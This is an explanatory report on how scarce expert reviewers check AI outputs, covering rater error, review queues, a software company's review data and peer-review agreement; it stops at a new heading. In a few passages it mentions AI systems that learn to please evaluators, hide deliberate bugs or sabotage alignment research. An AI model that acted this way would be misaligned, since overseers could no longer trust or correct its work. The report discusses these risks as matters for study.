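# Scarce expert review in AI evaluation: single raters, outside contestants, internal use and independent testing

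## How AI outputs are checked, and where an expert is needed

Checking an AI output, such as a proof, a program, a research proposal or a report, means deciding whether it meets the requirement set for it. A machine can check some outputs in a fraction of a second, but only a few people know enough to check others, and they may need days for each one. AI systems now produce such expert-level work faster than those people can read it. In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) note in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal version that a machine could check. Review capacity is the number of outputs that the available qualified people can check properly in a given time. How much of that capacity one output uses depends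 on how it is checked and what the verdict is for.

### The parts of a check

A check has a standard, some evidence, a verdict and a person responsible for that verdict. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The standard is that it does so for every pair. The evidence comes from running it on pairs such as 15 and 20, for which it should return 5. An engineer uses these runs to reach a verdict of pass or fail, and whoever puts the function into a product is responsible if the verdict was wrong.

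Even here the evidence covers less than the standard requires, because nobody can run every pair. Eigner and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what a tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool reports reliably on the artefact, but it does not ensure that the artefact matches the claim. If a paper describes one group of patients and the statistical script uses another, the p-value may be calculated correctly but does not test the paper's claim.

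Some mismatches cannot be settled until a person chooses a reading. "The largest value is 0.37" could mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure, and the statement might be true on one reading and false on the other. When Eigner and colleagues ran their software on a small example, it split an ambiguous claim into two readings, refuted one and proved the other. Only the person responsible for the claim can settle which reading was meant. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes rules for AI-assisted work in information theory, likewise leaves responsibility with the human authors, however much of the argument a machine wrote. It also holds that the standing of the whole work depends on its weakest essential part, so formally verifying one theorem does little for a paper if nobody has examined its other essential step.

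The person who judges an output is called a rater, or a reviewer if the output is code or a paper. Raters can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, which passes an invalid output, and a false rejection, which rejects a valid one. An output is valid if it actually meets the requirement, whatever the rater thinks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a formal target for an automatic verifier: maximise Pr[reject | invalid] while keeping Pr[reject | valid] below a small tolerance τ. The limit on false rejections is needed because a verifier could otherwise avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything.

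### From automatic tests to overall judgement

Checking AI outputs with automatic tests or known answers requires the least expertise at the time of the check. One problem in HumanEval, a set of small programming problems published by OpenAI, is to write a function that detects whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Seven prepared cases determine whether the code passes. Expert judgement was needed earlier, to write those cases, and the result covers only what they test. Eigner and colleagues cite work in which researchers made the tests of a standard coding benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the solutions previously counted as correct then failed.

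A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee, because it covers every case of the formal statement. The AI writes a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks that each step follows from the axioms. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. For example, Eigner and colleagues mention a Lean estimate that has m+5 derivatives where the author's text has m+4.

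Checking experiments requires more expert judgment. Suppose an AI research agent reports that a language model, after further training on insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated tasks. (Human researchers published such a finding in 2025.) Another team can repeat the training and count the misbehaviour to rule out an invented or accidental result. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the experiment isolates the cause and whether what the team counted as "misbehaviour" is what matters.

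There may be no test to run on an argument, but a rater can score it with a rubric, a written set of criteria with instructions for scoring each. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to build LMCA, a collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. An earlier announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, lists the seven things that raters score, including an argument's strength, correctness and centrality to the position it attacks. The rubric tells raters what to look for, but they still have to understand the argument. Rubrics also work in more closed domains. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues describe a contest in which jury members of the International Linguistics Olympiad graded AI solutions to linguistic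 puzzles with the same rubrics they use for human contestants.

Some AI outputs need an expert's overall judgement. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, for example, is open to original essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI, and a committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will decide which are best. There is no test suite or answer key for such an essay, and a point-by-point rubric might miss what makes it good.

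Most real outputs need more than one kind of check. A paper may contain code that a machine can test, a proof that Lean can check, and a discussion of what both mean, which only a specialist can assess. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) links the pace of progress to the effort of checking: parts of mathematics and computing where a checker can run a program or recompute a number have moved fast, while open-ended theory still depends on slow verification.

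### Why conceptual research is harder to evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why some research is hard to check. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, and Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, evaluators check whether a clear metric improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. "Normal science" requires fuzzier judgements about whether an experiment was well conducted or a hypothesis fits the data, but repeated experiments help correct those judgements. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because its formal methods of evaluation are strong even when humans apply them by hand. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, so evaluators can only think and argue about it, and no later result shows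 who was right.

Work belongs in this last category because of how it can be evaluated when someone has to judge it, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He does count philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates. He finds the human record weak in these areas, where disagreements last far longer than in the empirical sciences. He thinks parts of alignment research look similar, such as an overall argument that a planned AI system is safe enough to deploy.

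Carlsmith also separates output-focused from process-focused evaluation. One can judge a string theory textbook by its output, by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or by its process, by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two, often without the evaluator noticing. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob does not seem able to invent such an alibi. The same details would be much weaker evidence if they came from a superintelligence. Code review also mixes the two. A manager's checks may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose, which is tolerable as long as the manager has good reason to think the employee is not hiding any.

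Reviewers often have little evidence about how an AI system produced its output. Someone reviewing a colleague's paper can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get it right, but an AI system may have learned to produce whatever pleases its evaluators. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on reading the output itself, a check that is least reliable in conceptual work. The organisers of the philosophy competition ask entrants to report how they produced each essay, which provides a little of the missing evidence.

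Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge, so errors will pass undetected even if no AI system intends sabotage. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He calls his scheme highly simplified, and thinks it is unclear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate in practice. One reason for hope is that philosophers agree more on what counts as a good argument than on conclusions. LMCA depends on this agreement, since its raters score arguments without settling the final question. This makes rating easier, but there is still no answer key, and a blind spot shared by all the raters would go unnoticed.

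### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for handling AI output assume that checking is easier than producing. Bonato (2018), in *Checking is easier than finding?*, calls this seemingly obvious to anyone who has solved a Sudoku. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, uses the same puzzle to present the asymmetry as one of the most important ideas in AI. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a child can check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the original clues are still in place. The check is the same whoever or whatever filled in the grid. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly NP. Whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP.

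Whether an output is easier to check than to produce depends on what the producer hands over. Anyone can multiply two large primes to get a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone given only the product may have to factor it to confirm that, which no ordinary computer can do if the number is large enough. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check is quick. A completed Sudoku grid contains all the evidence that it is correct, as does a complete formal proof of the right statement.

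Spot checks are not enough to verify a long argument in prose. If the conclusion of a 200-step argument depends on step 140, and that step is wrong, a reviewer who examines 20 steps at random has a one-in-ten chance of looking at it, and even then has to recognise the error. To rule out such an error, the reviewer must check every step, including unstated assumptions. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) attributes much of this work to the form of the research paper. Prose presents claims in an order that reads well and only hints at how they depend on one another, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument's structure before testing it.

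A reviewer's report of a fault is also easier to check than a report of no faults. A reviewer who finds a fault can point to it, and others can usually confirm it quickly, but when a reviewer finds none, colleagues must either trust the review or repeat it.

Finding a valid 200-step argument is probably still harder than checking one, as is commonly claimed. But reviewers also receive invalid arguments, and an AI system can easily write one that looks valid. Mathematicians had a mild version of this problem long before AI. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) mentions the steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis sent to anyone with a public email address. Experts could probably dismiss many of those at a glance because they were clumsily presented, but that cue is disappearing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three AI-written pieces of economic theory and finds that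 a finished look was the wrong signal to trust, as one of them had no numerical cross-check behind any of its claims. Three pieces cannot establish a correlation, as the author concedes, but they do show that polished work can lack verification.

### What a verdict is for

Sometimes a rater has to certify a single output, for example that a proof is correct or that code can go into a product. The rater must then examine all the essential parts of that output, because a good average record on other outputs gives little assurance about this one. People can easily confuse such certification with a measure of reliability, as the results of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, show. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* reports that on seven of the ten problems in the project's second batch, at least one submission from the four systems tested received a passing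 grade from an expert. Each pass certifies a solution, but the total of seven reveals much less about how often a given system fails. If every system had submitted one solution per problem, seven passes out of forty would have been enough to reach that total.

A harsh rater is less of a problem when comparing two systems, because being equally harsh on both does not change their ranking. A rater who favours one system's style can still reverse it. The same is true in LMCA, where models act as the judges. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the human experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation stays the same if the humans mark every argument ten points too low, but it changes if they overrate one kind of argument, and models that share that preference will then rank higher.

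Estimating a failure rate requires a random sample, but the rater's verdicts can be imperfect if someone has measured the rater's error rates. Let p be the true share of invalid outputs, d the chance that the rater rejects an invalid output, and f the chance that the rater rejects a valid one. The rater rejects a share r = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (r − f)/(d − f). With d = 0.8, f = 0.05 and 12.5 per cent of outputs rejected, the true failure rate is 10 per cent. The same rater would be poor at certifying individual outputs, because about one in 44 of the accepted outputs would still be invalid, with no way to tell which. Sample size also limits the estimate. Even with perfect verdicts, finding no failures in 300 random outputs rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

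The formula also assumes that d and f are the same for the outputs under test as for the outputs on which they were measured. This may not hold when many pieces of AI research feed into one safety assessment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that errors in these pieces are likely to be correlated, because the pieces share assumptions and methods and the agents that wrote them share weights. A rater who misses such an error in one piece may well miss it in all the others where it appears.

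### Who gives the verdict

In single-rater review, one person's verdict on an output is final. LMCA comes close, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of its 1,461 arguments, though other researchers also rated some of them. Outside contestants are people from outside the developer's staff who compete, usually for a prize, to find faults in a system or its outputs. In dogfooding, a developer uses its own system in its daily work, partly to find faults. Independent evaluation is testing by a body that neither built the system nor answers to those who did.

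## How review becomes the limit when output grows

When one person's verdict is final, that person's working hours limit how many outputs get a verdict. In an invented example, a specialist has 30 hours a week for checking and needs 1.5 hours per output, so she can review 20 outputs a week. An AI system produces 200 outputs a week, of which 5 per cent, or 10, are valid. She can check 10 per cent of what arrives, and the backlog grows by 180 a week. After ten weeks, 1,800 outputs are waiting, which would take her 90 weeks to check even if the system produced nothing more.

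If she picks outputs at random and judges them perfectly, she finds one valid output a week on average and leaves nine unread. Doubling the system's production to 400 doesn't help, because she still reads 20 and still finds one valid output on average. A higher share of valid outputs would help, as would a second specialist or a machine filter that picks better than chance. The shortage of specialists also favours single-rater review, because two specialists can review 40 outputs a week if they work separately, but only 20 if both must judge each one.

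*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) measures overload as "verification pressure", which is the number of claims arriving in a period, times the effort needed to check each one, divided by the checking capacity in that period. Here it is 200 × 1.5 / 30 = 10. When the ratio is above 1, reviewers have to choose what to check. The effort per item matters as much as the number of items. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting the flow of material into human review, compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. An AI system that starts writing the longer kind adds to reviewers' load even if it produces no more applications than before.

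### Why queues form below full capacity

Suppose the AI system slows down to a rate the specialist can handle. Outputs will still wait, because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an output's arrival to its verdict is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With a capacity of 20 reviews a week, the formula gives these values:

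| Arrivals per week | Reviewer's idle hours per week | Average time to a verdict | Average number of outputs in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.1 weeks | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.25 weeks | 4 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.5 weeks | 9 |
| 19 | 1.5 | 1 week | 19 |
| 20 or more | 0 | no steady state | no steady state |

Going from 16 arrivals to 19 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average time to get an output reviewed. At 20, average demand matches capacity, but the queue still never settles at a stable length, because a reviewer with nothing to do on Monday morning can't use those hours on a busy Thursday.

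The formula assumes one reviewer who takes outputs in order of arrival and turns none away. It also assumes that outputs arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution. In that distribution, most reviews are short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a review does not help predict how much remains. Real review probably breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, a developer might release outputs in large batches, which would make the waits longer.

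Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, drop the assumption about review times. They treat an organisation as one queue for the attention of its scarce reviewers, and use a standard result for the average wait before work on an item begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, s is the average time a review takes, and c² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). If review times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1, and adding s for the review itself gives the simple formula again. If every review took exactly 1.5 hours, c² would be zero, and at 19 arrivals a week the total time would fall from a week to just over half a week.

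AI assistance can raise c² because a reviewer approves AI drafts quickly, but a missed error occasionally leads to a long repair. Suppose, with invented figures again, that each week a team has 30 hours of attention and receives 16 tasks. Each task takes exactly 1.5 hours by hand. With AI, each takes half an hour to review, and one in twenty later needs 16 hours of repair. The average time per task falls from 1.5 hours to 1.3, but the average wait before the team starts a task rises from 0.1 weeks to 0.4. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between shorter task times and longer waits the variance wedge.

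The same AI tool harms a team that had time to spare but helps one that was nearly overwhelmed. At 19.8 tasks a week, a team working without AI can barely keep up, and the average wait is about 2.5 weeks. The tool cuts that to 1.1 weeks. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI can let a team that is already past its limit keep up only if review plus expected repair takes less human time than doing the task by hand and enough of the tasks go through the AI.

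### The ceiling on speed-up

Even without a queue, review time limits how much the whole job speeds up when generation gets faster. Suppose a piece of work takes 4.5 hours to write and 1.5 hours to review. If an AI system writes it instantly, the review still takes 1.5 hours, so the job gets at most four times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If generation takes a share g of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − g) + g/k) times faster. In this example g is three quarters, so writing ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.1 times faster.

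The ceiling drops if AI-written work takes longer to review, as it might when nobody on the team remembers why the text or code looks as it does. If review takes three hours instead of 1.5, even instant generation only doubles the speed. A team can exceed the ceiling by leaving some work unreviewed.

### What one software company did

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software company under this kind of pressure. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes, normally for colleagues to review, and merging adds it to the main code. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to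 April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI coding tools and when.

The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This difference-in-differences design is called "staggered" because developers started at different times. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests before they had the tools. The analysis covered the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never used the tools according to the logs.

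Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI. In their main estimate, a developer using AI as heavily as the company did in April 2026 produced about 1.46 times as many pull requests as before. Output jumped by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption, one of them not statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

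Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review (at least one human comment) fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The researchers report these figures as simple trends over time at one company, unlike the estimates for individual developers.

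Reviewers gave substantive reviews to more pull requests than before, even though the percentage fell. Twenty-one per cent of 3.1 times the volume is about 1.7 times the earlier number, so this kind of review roughly kept pace with the number of reviewers. Over the same period, pull requests that no human reviewed went from 11 per cent of the old volume to 32 per cent of the new, about nine times as many.

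Delays rose at first, as a queueing model would predict. The researchers tracked the time from a developer's first saved change to the merge, and reported the time that only one in ten merged pull requests exceeded. This figure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Overall delays fell because the company sent a smaller share of its code through careful review, not because that review became faster.

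Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change, often because it caused trouble) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out harm to quality. Revert counts don't capture unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain, and the changes the company labeled as AI-written may have been mostly safer ones. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new repositories, where the tools seem to help most, so the researchers treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

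A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, and a smaller share of the pull requests now had a human reviewer, so more faults may have gone unnoticed. But much of the review the company gave up may have been catching very little, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why a firm might release unchecked work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a general explanation for why firms let work through unchecked. The paper presents a theoretical model, so its conclusions rest on assumptions about how two costs behave, not on measurements. The first is the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. In the simplest version of the model, this cost is i/K, where i is the difficulty of the task and K combines computing power and knowledge, so doubling K halves the cost of automating any task.

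The cost of verifying a task is w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before an error becomes apparent, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. The formula does not include computing power, K, so more of it does not make human checking cheaper. The delay t ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for a bad investment. It counts towards the cost because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until the result is known. This idea of cost is much broader than the 1.5 hours in the specialist's week, and it makes work whose errors appear slowly look very expensive to verify.

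In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a human wage, and pays for verification only when that costs less than the firm's budget for it. As K grows, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will release this work unverified rather than wait for someone to check it, because the firm gets the savings while others bear much of the harm.

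Skipping a check can be rational for the firm, as some invented figures show. Suppose a check costs $300 and would catch any fault, 5 per cent of outputs are faulty, and each fault does $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $500 per output, so the check is worth paying for. But if the firm has to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its expected loss is $100, and it saves $200 by skipping the check. Waiting costs the firm even more when a competitor is about to release a similar product.

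Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying experts to verify work where failure would hurt the firm itself, as in health care or finance, and to skip verification where harm is spread across many people or appears late. In Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini compares the result of skipping it to technical debt that builds up unseen and eventually comes due.

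The software company fits the first half of this account fairly well. Its merge rate stayed roughly flat as volume grew, so the extra code went into the product instead of piling up. But the company still checked its code, with automated review covering most of it by the end, and the study provides no evidence of hidden damage or costs passed on to others. One company's behaviour is also weak support for a claim about the whole economy.

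### How better accuracy can still mean more errors

Improving the AI system leaves reviewers with fewer errors to catch only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than volume grows. The number of errors is the volume times the error rate, so if volume triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times what it was. For the number to stay the same, the error rate would have to fall to a third of what it was.

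Fixed review capacity makes this worse. Suppose an organisation uses 1,000 outputs a month, 4 per cent of them faulty, and its reviewers can check 500 and catch every fault in those. They find 20 faults, and another 20 get through. If volume then rises to 3,000 and the error rate falls to 2 per cent, the reviewers still check 500 but find only 10 faults, while 50 get through in the 2,500 unchecked outputs. The reviewers see the error rate halve, yet two and a half times as many faults are in use. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors can grow without prompting any response.

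Whether the number of failures matters more than the failure rate depends on the use. Someone who looks up a single result cares about the chance that it is wrong, which has fallen. The organisation also has almost 2,000 more good outputs. Naito argues that the number of failures is what counts in areas such as patents, court filings and peer review, where a single error can do serious or irreversible harm. For a tool that suggests headlines, the rate is probably the better guide.

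More accurate output also removes only some of the reviewer's work. Naito divides the work on each item into identifying what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgement. Greater accuracy mainly reduces the effort of judging. For example, a patent examiner who accepts more applications because they are better still has to process each one.

### When it makes sense to check less

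The software company's record can also be read more favourably, because people should check fewer outputs as the outputs improve. Suppose a check takes 1.5 hours and catches 80 per cent of faults, and each missed fault takes 40 hours to repair. A check saves more time than it takes when the chance of a fault is above 1.5/(0.8 × 40), or about 4.7 per cent. When 10 per cent of outputs are faulty, the average check saves 3.2 hours of repair. At 2 per cent, it saves about 40 minutes but takes 90, so the reviewer should spend the time on something else.

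That calculation depends heavily on the 40-hour figure. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, describe how a mistake takes more work to correct when researchers build on an unexamined claim, since each later step that depends on it may need to be redone. If a missed fault takes 400 hours to correct because ten other results rest on it, checking is worthwhile at any fault rate above about 0.5 per cent, so an improvement from 10 to 2 per cent would be no reason to stop.

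The reviewer also has to know the fault rate, and the main way to learn it is to check outputs. A team that stops checking because last year's rate was 2 per cent will not learn that this year's is 6. This is a reason to keep reviewing a random sample even when each check isn't worth the reviewer's time on its own.

There is a less comforting reason why checking less can be rational. Bartolucci and Vivo show that reviewers facing a long queue should let riskier outputs through, because each hour spent on one output delays all the others. In the example with 40 hours of repair, suppose every hour of review also causes delays worth two hours elsewhere. A check now effectively costs 4.5 hours, and the threshold rises from 4.7 to about 14 per cent. The reviewer should now wave through an output with a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, although the output is no better than before. (Hurried reviewers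 may also miss more of the faults in what they do check.)

A fall in checking is good news if better outputs caused it, but not if a longer queue did. At the software company, the timing suggests that the queue was the cause. Delays rose through 2025, then came down while the share of code with human review was falling. Reviewers also don't seem to have treated AI-written code as safer to skip. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. But the study didn't directly measure how often the code was faulty, so better code may explain part of the fall in review.

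### Why more experts are slow to arrive

The specialist in the opening example would need nine equally skilled colleagues to keep up with 200 outputs a week, and the ten of them would have no slack. If the AI system's output keeps growing, so does the number of colleagues needed. Naito calculates that if each year the load grows by a fixed percentage and hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity otherwise stays constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

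Naito has not calibrated this model to any real institution, and the conclusion depends on capacity growing more slowly than the load. If AI tools let each reviewer check, say, 30 per cent more every year without loss of quality, capacity would keep up. Hiring cannot sustain that rate for long, because new reviewers need to know the field. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, a claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may not be able to assess it at all.

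Training novices also takes time from experts who are already short of it. If the specialist spends six of her 30 hours teaching, her capacity drops from 20 outputs a week to 16. With 16 outputs arriving each week, each one used to spend an average of a quarter of a week in her queue, but now the queue has no steady state. The backlog grows during training, though the training may still be worthwhile once the trainee can work alone.

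Catalini and colleagues build the slowness into their model. Experience grows with practice and fades at a fixed rate, so that

change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience,

where d is the share that fades each year. If d is 10 per cent and people permanently double their practice, after five years their experience has moved only about 39 per cent of the way to its new level. The equation also shows how AI could shrink the supply of experts. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if AI takes over that work, fewer of them become capable of checking it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

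As early evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace the work, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it to assist. The research measured jobs, not skills, and it will take years to see whether having fewer junior workers leads to having fewer experts. Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience, and AI could make it cheaper and better suited to each learner. Catalini and colleagues expect it to bring trainees up to the current state of a field but no further, because a machine can learn to do any task that can be simulated perfectly.

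## How far one expert's verdict can be trusted

While qualified experts remain scarce, many outputs will get a verdict from only one. That person may slip on a particular output, for example by misreading a line, or may be consistently more lenient or severe than colleagues. Slips tend to cancel out over many outputs, but consistent leniency or severity pushes every score in the same direction.

### Leniency and random error

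Suppose a developer wants to know the average quality of an AI system's work, and has R raters each score the same n outputs. If someone repeated the exercise with new raters and new outputs, the average score would come out differently. Its variance is

variance of the mean = rater variance/R + output variance/n + residual variance/(nR).

Rater variance measures how much raters differ in leniency, and output variance how much the outputs differ in quality. The residual covers everything else, including slips and differences of opinion about particular outputs. With invented values of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.25, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is as follows:

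| Raters | Outputs | Scores collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.15 |

Having one rater score ten times as many outputs barely reduces the standard error, because the rater variance of 0.04 alone keeps it at 0.2 or above. Four raters give a smaller error with a tenth as many scores. If each of the four scored a different 25 outputs, the error would fall further, to about 0.12, but no one could measure how often two raters disagree about the same output.

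Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated these variances from about 6,000 scores that reviewers gave on a ten-point scale in 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's leniency and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the remainder.

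Leniency was therefore the smallest of the three. When one reviewer scores one paper, the error variance is 0.24 + 1.27 = 1.51, which is more than the variance of 1.28 between papers. Conference organisers can estimate a reviewer's leniency from the other papers the reviewer scored and subtract it, though the larger component, 1.27, remains. But when one reviewer scores 100 papers to find their average quality, leniency accounts for about nine tenths of the error variance.

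### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest test of a rater is to have a second one judge the same outputs and count how often they agree. This can make the raters look more reliable than they are, because they will agree on some outputs by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs and each passes 80. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and split on the other 20, so they agree 80 per cent of the time. If each had passed 80 outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

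Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low value reflects the raters' disagreement about failures, since each passes half of the 20 outputs that the other fails. If each rater had passed 50 outputs instead of 80, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

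Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both pick papers by number of references, so they agree perfectly but choose badly.

### How often experts agree about finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experienced professionals agreed when grading work. It describes OpenAI's test of AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI and some by a human professional, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. A verdict was scored 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a clear preference counted as half agreement.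 Average agreement was 70.8 per cent.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how much agreement to expect by chance. They consider kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable to ordered scores like these, although weighted versions of kappa are designed for such scores. If, for example, graders preferred the human's work 60 per cent of the time and the AI's 30 per cent, and called the rest ties, chance agreement would be 55 per cent and the equivalent of kappa about 0.35. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7 per cent of the time, which looks close to human performance partly because the professionals agreed so little with each other.

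NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, in which neither committee knew that another had the same paper. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1 per cent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.34. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, which gives almost the same kappa.

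The disagreement looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement was weakest on the top papers. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Much of this disagreement need not be error. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what had happened, and received replies about 99 papers. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45 per cent they stood by their committee's decision, and in the remaining 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. But some disputes arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper and the other hadn't. The committee that missed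 the problem made a mistake, and an author or user who saw only its verdict would not have known.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their later citations. Scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among rejected ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. But citations are a rough measure of merit, and a correlation is harder to find among accepted papers because nearly all of them scored well.

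A single reviewer would presumably be less reliable than these committees, each of which had several. If reviewers' opinions were independent, the 2014 variances would imply a correlation of about 0.50 between two single reviewers' scores (after correcting for leniency) and about 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The actual correlation between committees was 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence regard as consistent with 0.50 but which is well short of 0.75. Adding reviewers seems to have helped less than independence would imply, and the experiment does not show why.

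### Judging research proposals

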